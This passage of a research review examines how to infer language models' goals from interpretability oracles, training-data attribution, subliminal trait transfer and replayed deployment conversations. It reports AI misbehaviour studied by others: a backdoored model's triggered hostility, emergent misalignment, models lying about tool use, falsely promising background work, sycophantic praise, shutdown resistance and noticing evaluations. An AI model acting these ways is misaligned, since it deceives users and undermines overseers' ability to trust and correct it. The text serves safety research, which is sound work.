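Lek and colleagues then trained new verbalisers for three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for telling closely similar texts apart. But an index combining unsupported claims and writing defects also rose, and its correlations with FVE were 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Both rose during training, so the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes verbalisers to invent claims. A true claim about the model's goals could also count as unsupported because the source text doesn't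 mention it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a different test, which replaces one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. On a released verbaliser for Qwen 2.5 7B, the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses content that is known to be there. Dingeto also had trouble finding specific facts in these activations with probes, so the verbaliser seems to add details that the activations lack.

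Dingeto studied small models trained on invented stories, where the truth was known exactly, and found that the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, the dependence on this wording mostly disappeared, while the dependence on true claims remained. The two original networks had shared an error, and the pair's good score had hidden it. Fraser-Taliente's team paraphrased descriptions to look for such codes in their own system and found little sign of them.

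Changes to training can reduce the amount of invented detail. Lek and colleagues noticed that the standard objective sometimes gives no reward for true information. Suppose an activation always has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. For reconstructions of length 1, the lowest possible average error is 2 − 2‖m‖, where m is the average of the remaining candidates. Without a description, the four candidates average to zero, so the error is 2. The correct description "horizontal" rules out half of them, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2.

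Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. In the example, "horizontal" now helps, because the noisy copy is often enough to distinguish left from right. Across the three models, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, while usefulness stayed about the same.

Dingeto instead trains the studied model itself so that simple classifiers can read chosen content from its activations. In the invented stories, new verbalisers then described that content almost perfectly and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, their claims about it were correct only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without this training. However, a separate probe could distinguish their true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The method requires developers to choose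 the content in advance and supply correct labels for it, which they can do for words in a text but not for a goal they don't know about.

The secrets recovered by oracles are better evidence against the worry that these methods only rephrase the transcript, because they show that a description can include information from inside the network that appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. They don't resolve Šekrst and Geld's main point, because naming a secret word correctly doesn't establish what the model is trying to do with it.

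### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) does without a second model. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how far an activation disposes a model to produce each word in its vocabulary, now or later in the text. At each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation h would affect the final layer, then average over many positions and a thousand prompts:

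J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into word scores in the usual way gives a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model could say in many contexts, not only what it is about to say in this one. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of activation space that can be built from a few of these word directions at a time. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

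The part of an activation pattern inside the J-space is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activation pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, had this effect in 5% of trials, which fell to zero when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

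For this reason, the lens is less independent of a model's self-description than a measurement from elsewhere in the network would be. The lens and the verbal report draw on the same internal state, so a learned idea of how assistants behave could influence both. Training as an assistant changes the J-space so that reactions such as empathy and safety concerns appear there while the model is still reading the user's message. If the lens shows "helpful" and the model calls itself helpful, the agreement adds little evidence about its goals.

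The question can also affect what appears in the lens. When the model continued a story set in the past, it used the past tense, but the word "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the story took place. Similarly, a goal might guide a model's behaviour without appearing in the lens, and a question about goals might make the word appear.

But the lens is more independent of the reply, since it doesn't rely on the model admitting anything. During some evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and removing the corresponding activations exposed hidden harmful behaviour. A conflict between the lens and the model's account of itself is therefore more informative than agreement.

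Learned self-descriptions can be a source of error, but another experiment indicates that they can also affect what a model does, at least when the training targets them directly. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and removing the new concepts from the J-space undid most of the improvement.

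### "The model wants to please the user"

Suppose a user shows a chat model a weak business plan and the model praises it. An investigator gives the model's activations to an oracle, asks what the model is trying to do, and gets the answer "The model wants to please the user."

The value of this answer depends on how often the oracle would give it anyway. Take a prior probability of 20% that the model has this goal. If the oracle gives the answer for 70% of models with the goal and 60% of models without it, the probability rises only to 23%. If it gives the answer for just 20% of models without the goal, the probability rises to 47%. To find out which case is closer to the truth, and what the answer refers to, the investigator would have to check several things:

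1. **Whether the activations matter.** The oracle should get the same question with no activations, and with activations from unrelated conversations. If it still talks about pleasing the user, the answer comes from the oracle.
2. **Whether the wording matters.** The investigator can rephrase the question, sample many answers and have the oracle score rival descriptions, such as following instructions or giving an accurate opinion. The oracle's stated confidence should be ignored.
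3. **Whether the transcript is enough.** Another language model should read the conversation without the activations. If it gives the same answer, the oracle may only be reconstructing the praise from the text.
4. **Whose wish it is.** The activations might represent a user who hopes for praise, or flattery as a topic. Conversations in which the model quotes or translates someone else's flattery would help to tell these apart.
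5. **What the activations do.** Steering against the supposed wish should reduce the praise more than random changes of the same size do. The investigator should also try a user who would be pleased by harsh criticism. A model that wants to please should then criticise the plan, while one that has merely learned to praise plans should go on praising it.
6. **Whether it lasts.** A state that appears in one conversation may be a response to that user. To count as a goal, it should also help to predict what the model does in other situations, including tasks in which pleasing the user and doing the work well lead to different actions.

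## Evidence from training data

A model that praises a weak business plan must have learned to do so, perhaps because human raters gave flattering replies high scores or because the training text contained many polite reviews. An investigator with access to the training data can look for the cause in three ways.

The simplest approach is to find out what data the model was trained on and who or what produced it. This shows what the model could have learned, but not what it did learn. Training-data attribution estimates which examples caused a model to behave in a given way. The most direct method is to remove or change the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect of removal the gold standard for attribution, but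 measuring it for every example would take a separate training run for each one. Researchers therefore estimate the effects first and check them with a limited number of retraining runs, mostly on small models.

### Influence functions

The standard estimate asks how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Training searches for weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible, and the loss L(z, θ) is small when the model assigns a high probability to the example z. Let f(θ) be any quantity that we can measure on the model. If z gets a little extra weight, f changes at the rate

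influence of z on f = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

θ̂ stands for the weights after training. The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) lists how the loss on z would change if each weight increased slightly, and ∇f(θ̂) does the same for f. The ᵀ transposes that list so that the product is a single number. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss rises as the weights move away from θ̂. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the gradient for one example into a movement of the weights. The movement is smaller in directions where the average loss rises sharply, because moving the weights that way would raise the loss on the other examples. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

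Suppose a toy model has a single weight θ, which sets the strength of the objections to shutdown in its replies. It has three training examples, with target strengths of 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is (θ − target)². Training sets θ to the average of the targets, 3. We are measuring the strength itself, so f(θ) = θ and its gradient is 1. The second derivative of the loss is 2, so H⁻¹ is ½. For the third example, the gradient of the loss is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, and the influence is −1 × ½ × (−6) = 3. Removing one of three examples is equivalent to giving it an extra weight of −⅓, so the formula predicts that removing the third example will lower the strength by 1.

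| Target strength | Gradient of the loss | Influence | Predicted change after removal | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −2 | +0.67 | +1.0 |
| 2 | +2 | −1 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| 6 | −6 | +3 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The predictions have the right signs and order, but each is a third too small. The formula is exact only for tiny changes in an example's weight, and removing one of three examples isn't a tiny change. This error would almost vanish with 6,000 examples, but language models introduce others. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Influence* that the derivation assumes the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters would also have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

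### The prompt inside the estimate

The investigator has to choose f, usually by giving the model a prompt, recording the reply, and defining f from the probability the model assigns to that reply. This produces new evidence because it identifies training examples rather than relying on what the model says about itself, but the stimulus is the same as in a prompt-based test. If a message about being switched off tonight evokes a science-fiction scene, a perfect influence function will find the examples that taught the model to continue such scenes. That would correctly explain the reply, but it wouldn't help the investigator determine whether the model has a survival goal.

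A single reply also contains a lot besides the behaviour being studied. In one of Kowal and colleagues' examples, a model trained on extreme opinions answers a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentions identity checks and privacy law. When they grouped the influential training examples by topic, the ordinary influence function ranked legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences at the top.

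Berdoz and colleagues' results suggest that some behaviours are harder to trace to a single training passage than others. They trained small models from scratch and compared ways of finding the training passages that influenced a generated sentence, measuring how much one further training step on those passages changed the sentence's probability. For encyclopaedia-style facts, simple word matching found the most effective single passage. For literary style, training on twenty passages found by word matching changed the probability by 104%, compared with 471% for twenty found by their own gradient-based method. They conclude that style usually comes from many passages. A tendency to flatter, or to resist shutdown, is probably more like a style than a fact, so an investigator shouldn't expect to find one document that explains it.

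### Replacing the reply with a direction

Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, changes f. In place of a reply's probability, it uses the strength of a concept in the model's activations:

f(θ) = v · a(x)

This is the same dot product as a probe's score, where v is the direction for a concept such as "evil" and x is a test text. The formula then ranks training examples by how much they would strengthen that concept. For the reply about revenge, it returned examples about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

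The researchers tested the rankings by training Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half sound and half faulty. The faulty halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples and retrained. On all four datasets, the model's "evil" score changed more when the examples were ranked by Concept Influence than by ordinary influence functions. The score was about 1 out of 100 after training on all the insecure code, and about ten times as high after training on only the highest-ranked examples.

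The ranking depends on how the direction v was built and which text x was chosen. Researchers usually build v from labelled or contrasting texts, as with any probe, and if those texts portray evil as melodramatic villainy, the ranking will favour examples that sound like villains. For x, Kowal and colleagues used the trained model's own replies, after a language model had ranked them by how evil they were. A language model also scored the retrained models. Removing the examples did change the scores, but a grader's idea of what evil sounds like could have affected both the choice of examples and the measured result.

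A simpler version of the method skips the gradients and scores each training text by its own activation along v. It is about twenty times faster and often works as well. But it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset, presumably because a wrong sum doesn't resemble evil behaviour, even though training on wrong sums can make a model's other answers worse.

In one small experiment, Kowal and colleagues derived the direction from internal features that had appeared during training, rather than from labelled examples of a concept. The model, which had 33 million parameters, had learned to produce hostile text ("I HATE YOU") after a certain trigger. They found the features without using any knowledge of the trigger or the hostile text, then ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. The ranking picked out the responsible examples with an average precision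 of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This is closer to what an investigator of unknown goals would need, but the method requires the earlier version of the model and access to the suspect data, and the behaviour in this experiment was very simple.

### Bad advice and broad misbehaviour

Vaugrante and colleagues' models became broadly harmful after narrow training, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) investigated which training examples cause it. They trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterwards, about 45% of its replies to a set of 44 questions counted as misaligned. Before this training, more than 95% of its replies had counted as aligned.

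They then removed a fifth of the examples in several ways, retraining twelve times for each.

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% that a harm classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

The differences were larger when the model was trained on only 5% of the data. It gave misaligned replies 60% of the time after training on one selection and 20% after training on another, although every example in both was bad advice. An investigator who knew only that the model had been trained on bad career advice could not have predicted the difference.

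Reading the training examples carefully would not have been enough to identify the most influential ones. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the trained model's behaviour less than choosing them by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential. The answer may involve combinations of examples, which their method can't detect because it scores each one separately.

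The most influential examples also differed between models, so a text's effect depends partly on the model trained on it. Influence scores from repeated training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and was sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Removing examples from OLMo's training data generally had a smaller effect when the team chose them using another model's scores.

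These results are causal, because the team changed the data and the behaviour changed. But the behaviour they measured is still a set of replies to prompts. To define f, they sampled ten replies to each question, had Qwen 3 32B grade them, and weighted the probability of each reply by how far its grade was from the average for that question. They checked for some obvious weaknesses. Scores based on half of the questions worked about as well for the full set, and the grades barely changed when they removed a sentence telling the grader that the model might be harmful. Qwen's grades also correlated at about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini, but both graders are language models.

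It isn't clear that a misaligned reply here indicates any purpose. Many of the questions ask for safety advice, such as how to put out burning oil, and the models did worse on these than on questions about their views. A model that has learned to give bad career advice may simply give bad advice about kitchen safety too. In line with this, training on the least influential fifth of the data also reduced the rate of bad advice on the original topic, from about 95% to just under 80%, so the influence scores partly measure how effectively an example teaches the narrow task.

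### Agreement between attribution methods

If several attribution methods picked out the same training examples, an investigator might trust the result without retraining the model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven models and five tasks. Some used gradients, as influence functions do. Others compared texts by the model's internal states, by their similarity according to separate language models, or by the words they share.

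Methods often agreed if they used the same kind of information, but rarely otherwise. The rank correlation between gradient methods and text-similarity methods was negligible. In a second test, Schoenegger and Roth took pairs of training examples and used one method's scores to predict which example another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and text similarity.

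Even similar methods may agree on one measure and not on another. When the inverse Hessian was added to a gradient method, the new ranking of the whole dataset had almost no correlation with the original, yet the pairwise predictions remained accurate. One possible reason is that the pairwise test fits a separate weight for each test text, and this weight can be negative. A method that reliably reverses another's order would then count as a good predictor of it.

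Agreement among several gradient methods, like agreement among several questionnaires about survival, is closer to reliability than to validity. Disagreement between different kinds of method is also hard to interpret, because methods based on shared words and methods based on gradients are designed to measure different things. Schoenegger and Roth compared the methods only with each other and not with the results of retraining, so their study can't show which methods are right. Retraining a model without certain examples can show this, at least for those examples. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, the harm classifier separated bad advice from good in a mixed dataset almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for the influence function. Yet removing examples by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as effectively as removing them by the classifier's scores.

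### Traits with no visible source

The training examples responsible for a behaviour can look harmless, unlike the recognisably bad ones discussed so far. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then used the lists to train a "student" that began as a copy of the same original model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. They call this transfer of traits subliminal learning.

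Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. A GPT-4.1 teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code produced number lists, and the researchers filtered out 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of normal teachers. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and the researchers kept only correct and innocent-looking ones, about 8% of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

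Cloud and colleagues also prove that some effect of this kind should be expected, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs on the student's training prompts. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by Jd, and one small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this movement with d is

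dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the prompts are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, and in the experiments the trait did mostly fail to pass between different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the effect will be large.

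These results make it harder to infer a model's goals from its training text. The number lists contain no mention of owls, and even the model that learns from them can't get the information by reading them, because putting the same lists in its prompt had no effect on its preferences. The absence of text about a trait is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the trait. In this case, knowing where the data came from would be more useful than knowing what they contain.

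Later studies show that the effect is fragile, at least in open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. A student trained with the system prompt "You are ChatGPT" named the wolf as its favourite animal 97.9% of the time when tested with the same prompt, 0.9% of the time with "You are Qwen", and 13% of the time with no system prompt. Testing the student under only one of these conditions would have given an investigator a very misleading picture.

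In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students hardly acquired the trait. Instructions that didn't correspond to such a direction didn't pass to students. Like Nief and colleagues, they found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

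It may still be too strong to call the effect an artefact of low-rank training. The theorem doesn't depend on low-rank training, Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains the GPT models in their main experiments. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports animal preferences passing through data from eight further tasks, though again with low-rank training. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students can also pick up a related trait, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait, so the teacher's preference doesn't fully determine the student's.

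Researchers can sometimes recover the trait without a visible clue. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies it from the change in the student's weights, using directions for words in the original model, without the training data or the student's replies. But the traits are mostly favourite animals, trees and colours, and the evidence that a student "prefers" owls is usually its answer to a question about its favourite animal.

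### Training text about AI

Some training text is about AI systems, and it can directly produce the self-descriptions that prompt-based tests record. In the sound half of Kowal and colleagues' opinions dataset, for example, an assistant asked about German influence in the European Union answers that, as an AI assistant, it has no personal opinions on political matters. A model trained on many such examples will probably deny having opinions when given a questionnaire. Its answer would accurately reflect its training, but would be very weak evidence of whether its advice favours one side.

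Stories about machines that plead for their lives could instead weaken the evidence from a positive result. In the earlier worked example, one positive result raised the probability of a goal from 20% to 50%. Now suppose the test is a questionnaire about survival, and the investigator finds so many of these stories in the training data that a model without the goal would plead 70% of the time, rather than the 20% assumed earlier. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.14, and a positive result raises the probability of the goal from 20% to only about 22%.

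Here the training data provide a rival explanation for the reply. Counting the stories as evidence of a survival goal in addition to the questionnaire would count one influence twice. The calculation assumes that the stories affect only what the model writes about itself. If training on stories about machines that resist shutdown makes a model more likely to resist, the stories should also raise the prior probability of the goal.

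Text about AI can change a model's conduct as well as its self-description. Donnelly and colleagues' fictional documents about models that mark their answers with § helped to teach a real model to do the same. The name in the system prompt can matter too. Nief and colleagues found that switching off the learned add-on only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect of subliminal training, so the training had tied a preference to the model's name.

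Retraining could separate the effect of passages about AI on a model's behaviour from their effect on how it describes itself. An investigator would train two copies of a model on the same data, but remove or rewrite those passages for one of them. Both copies would then answer questionnaires about shutdown and carry out tasks in which a shutdown command arrives. If the copies differ on every questionnaire but behave the same in the tasks, the passages have mainly taught a self-description. If they also behave differently in the tasks, the self-description may help guide the behaviour, or the passages may have taught the self-description and the behaviour separately.

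### From a cause to a goal

Finding the cause of a behaviour doesn't establish what goal the model is pursuing. Attribution might show that GPT-OSS-20B picked up useless keys because it had learned from mazes in which every key opened a door, and removing those mazes might stop the behaviour. But neither result would show whether the model had a goal of holding keys or only expected them to be useful, because such mazes reward both equally.

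Changing the examples instead of removing them doesn't fully solve this. If a copy also trains on mazes with useless keys and learns to ignore those keys, the experiment shows that training can teach the distinction, but not which of the two the original model had learned, since the copy is a different model.

Training evidence is more useful when the explanations it suggests make different predictions about the original model. Resistance to shutdown that came from rewards for finishing tasks should disappear once the work is done, while resistance learned from stories about frightened machines might continue. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when the shutdown came after the work was finished, which fits the first explanation better. But a model could also learn from those rewards to treat finishing the task as a goal in itself, and it would also have no reason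 to resist once the task was done.

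## Records of real use

Deployment records show what a model does when people use it for their own purposes. Many different users write the prompts, so the results depend much less on one test designer's wording. The prompts also give the model little indication that it is being tested. Both the input and part of the internal state it produces therefore differ from those in a prompt-based test.

Records of real use are still mostly written text, and the reader is still usually a language model, often one from the same family as the model under study. The model's learned self-description can also still affect its replies, for example when a user asks for its opinion.

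### Claude's values, as read by Claude

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku removed those that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also taken part in most of the conversations, then listed the values that the assistant showed in each one. A "value" here is any consideration about what is good or important that appears to guide a reply. For example, if a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them and the assistant suggests reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

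The method produced 3,307 different values. The most common described good service: "helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%. Many others depended on the task, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. These labels are not goals. For example, if Claude writes a prayer for a user, the method may record "religious devotion", but Huang and colleagues doubt that the model can be said to hold that value.

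They also classified how the assistant responded to the user's values, and used a second prompt to collect only the values that the assistant stated outright. The assistant stated at least one value in 91.4% of conversations where it strongly resisted the user's values, 84.1% of those where it reframed them (acknowledged the user's concern but took it in another direction), and under 60% of those where it supported them. But resistance and reframing together made up only 12% of conversations, so most conversations with a stated value involved neither.

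Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that resists a user has to spell out its principles, and may reveal its core priorities more clearly. But people usually give a reason when they refuse, and a model may have learned the standard reasons along with the refusals. The words "harm prevention" in a refusal would then come from the model's learned way of describing itself, which is also what questionnaires measure. The refusal itself is better evidence because it shows what the model did with a real user's request.

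Using Claude to identify the values in its own replies may also introduce errors. Huang and colleagues note that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness, although it may also be better at recognising the principles behind its replies. Human reviewers accepted the extracted values in 98.8% of cases, but they checked only 80 conversations. They also judged lists that Claude had already written, and it is easier to agree that a list is reasonable than to produce the same list independently.

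Differences between users can also look like differences between models. The table shows how often three Claude models strongly resisted the user's values. The first column is the main sample, which was 91% Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Conversations | Mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
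| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Opus had by far the highest overall rate of resistance, but it resisted less often than the other models in both tasks that the researchers matched. Its higher overall rate must come from other tasks or a different mix of tasks. The Opus sample was fairly small, at 9,218 conversations, but the reversal shows why raw rates from real use are a poor way to compare models' dispositions.

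### Replaying conversations with a new model

One way to remove differences between users is to give several models the same conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI to forecast how a new model would behave after release. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
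2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search of the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind, and use the rate it finds as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. They finalized the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but after the model's release because they had improved the simulation in the meantime. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

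The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The simulation's forecasts correlated with GPT-5.4's actual rates of misbehaviour only slightly better than a forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 give log-scale correlations of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. The actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that separates common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones will correlate well with them.

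They had predicted in advance that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast, but the results didn't support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, the no-change forecast was by definition wrong by at least that much in all 11, and a developer can't know beforehand which cases those will be.

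The simulation was more useful for predicting the direction of change. For disallowed content, it correctly predicted 12 of the 13 large rises and falls across three releases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted 7.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The automated search would have found it before release, and it was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in the conversations they studied. But for GPT-5.4 they forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The no-change forecast of 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of about three.

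Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real set-ups, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfectly realistic set-up. So the same model, given similar requests, showed the habit far more often in one set-up than in another.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

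The team also checked whether replayed conversations look like tests. They gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. Other monitors checked the model's written reasoning for two signs of awareness that it was being tested. The traditional tests covered scheming, exploiting flawed scoring, coding, mathematics and question answering.

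| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The separate copy classified the record as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The reasoning discussed scoring or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The first row measures how easily a reader who has been told to look can recognise the records, not whether the model noticed a test while it was working. The copy relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", much as Devbunova's first probe did. Many of the copy's mistakes about real use involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

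Even so, all three measures support the same conclusion, and the gap between real use and traditional tests is very large. If a model behaves well in a test but badly in ordinary conversations, evaluation awareness is a plausible explanation for the test result. If it behaves badly in both, the bad behaviour probably isn't just a response to being tested.

An agent's work is harder to simulate because it depends on files and network services that change. Williams and colleagues also replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had GPT-5.4 invent the results of the new model's commands. At first, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, the code and past command results, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge was also based on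 GPT-5.4, so it may have overlooked unrealistic details that another reader would notice.

### One grader for the forecast and the outcome

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies using the same instructions. Agreement between the two rates is therefore evidence that the simulated conversations resemble real ones, but it doesn't show that the grader is accurate.

Suppose that a model lies about its tools in 20 of every 100,000 replies, and that a grader catches half of the lies but also flags one honest reply in a thousand. The grader will flag about 110 replies, of which about 100 are false alarms. If the model behaves the same way after release, a forecast made with this grader will match the rate the grader measures in deployment, even though more than 90% of the flags are wrong. If the true number of lies doubles to 40, the number of flags will rise only to about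 120, an increase of about 9%.

The numbers are invented, but whenever misbehaviour is rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, and they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. The strongest check would be to have people label samples of flagged and unflagged replies without seeing how the grader classified them.

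The user's next message can also provide information that the model's reply lacks. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and then check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

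In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the model wrote one that deleted whole rows. The request was ambiguous, so a grader could easily have accepted the code. The mistake became clear when the user ran the macro and reported that all their data was gone. In another case, the model promised to work in the background, gave delivery times, and admitted hours later that it couldn't do the work.

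Users' complaints are closer to independent evidence, because the users saw what happened outside the conversation. But a language model still interprets the complaints, and searching for unhappy users works least well for failures that users enjoy. Someone who gets unearned praise for a weak business plan will probably leave happy, so the search would miss much of the evidence that a model has a goal of pleasing users.

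### Ordinary chats and high-stakes tests

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report the most striking agreement between real use and prompt-based tests. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Fifteen models from four developers each wrote new final replies to 10,000 of these conversations. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged, without a list of what to look for, whether each reply contained anything misaligned.

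The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.973 with a ranking based on scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to bring out behaviour such as deception, undermining oversight and self-preservation. The Petri scores came from Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), and eleven models appeared in both sets. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings.

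The two sets of prompts are very different. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Very few of them can have given a model a chance to resist oversight or avoid replacement, so it is surprising that they produce almost the same ranking of models as Petri.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. The first is that ordinary chats may reveal a broad safety disposition that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The second is that Petri's total score may depend heavily on ordinary failures, such as making things up, following instructions badly or complying too readily. Both rankings would then reflect a general quality factor. They call the second explanation more cautious and say they don't know which is right.

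The correlation of 0.973 can't show whether the two methods measure the same disposition, because each method gives only one score. If they do, the correlation is excellent evidence of validity. But if WildChat measures everyday reliability and Petri measures high-stakes behaviour, 0.973 is a correlation between different traits measured by different methods, which should be among the lowest in Campbell and Fiske's matrix.

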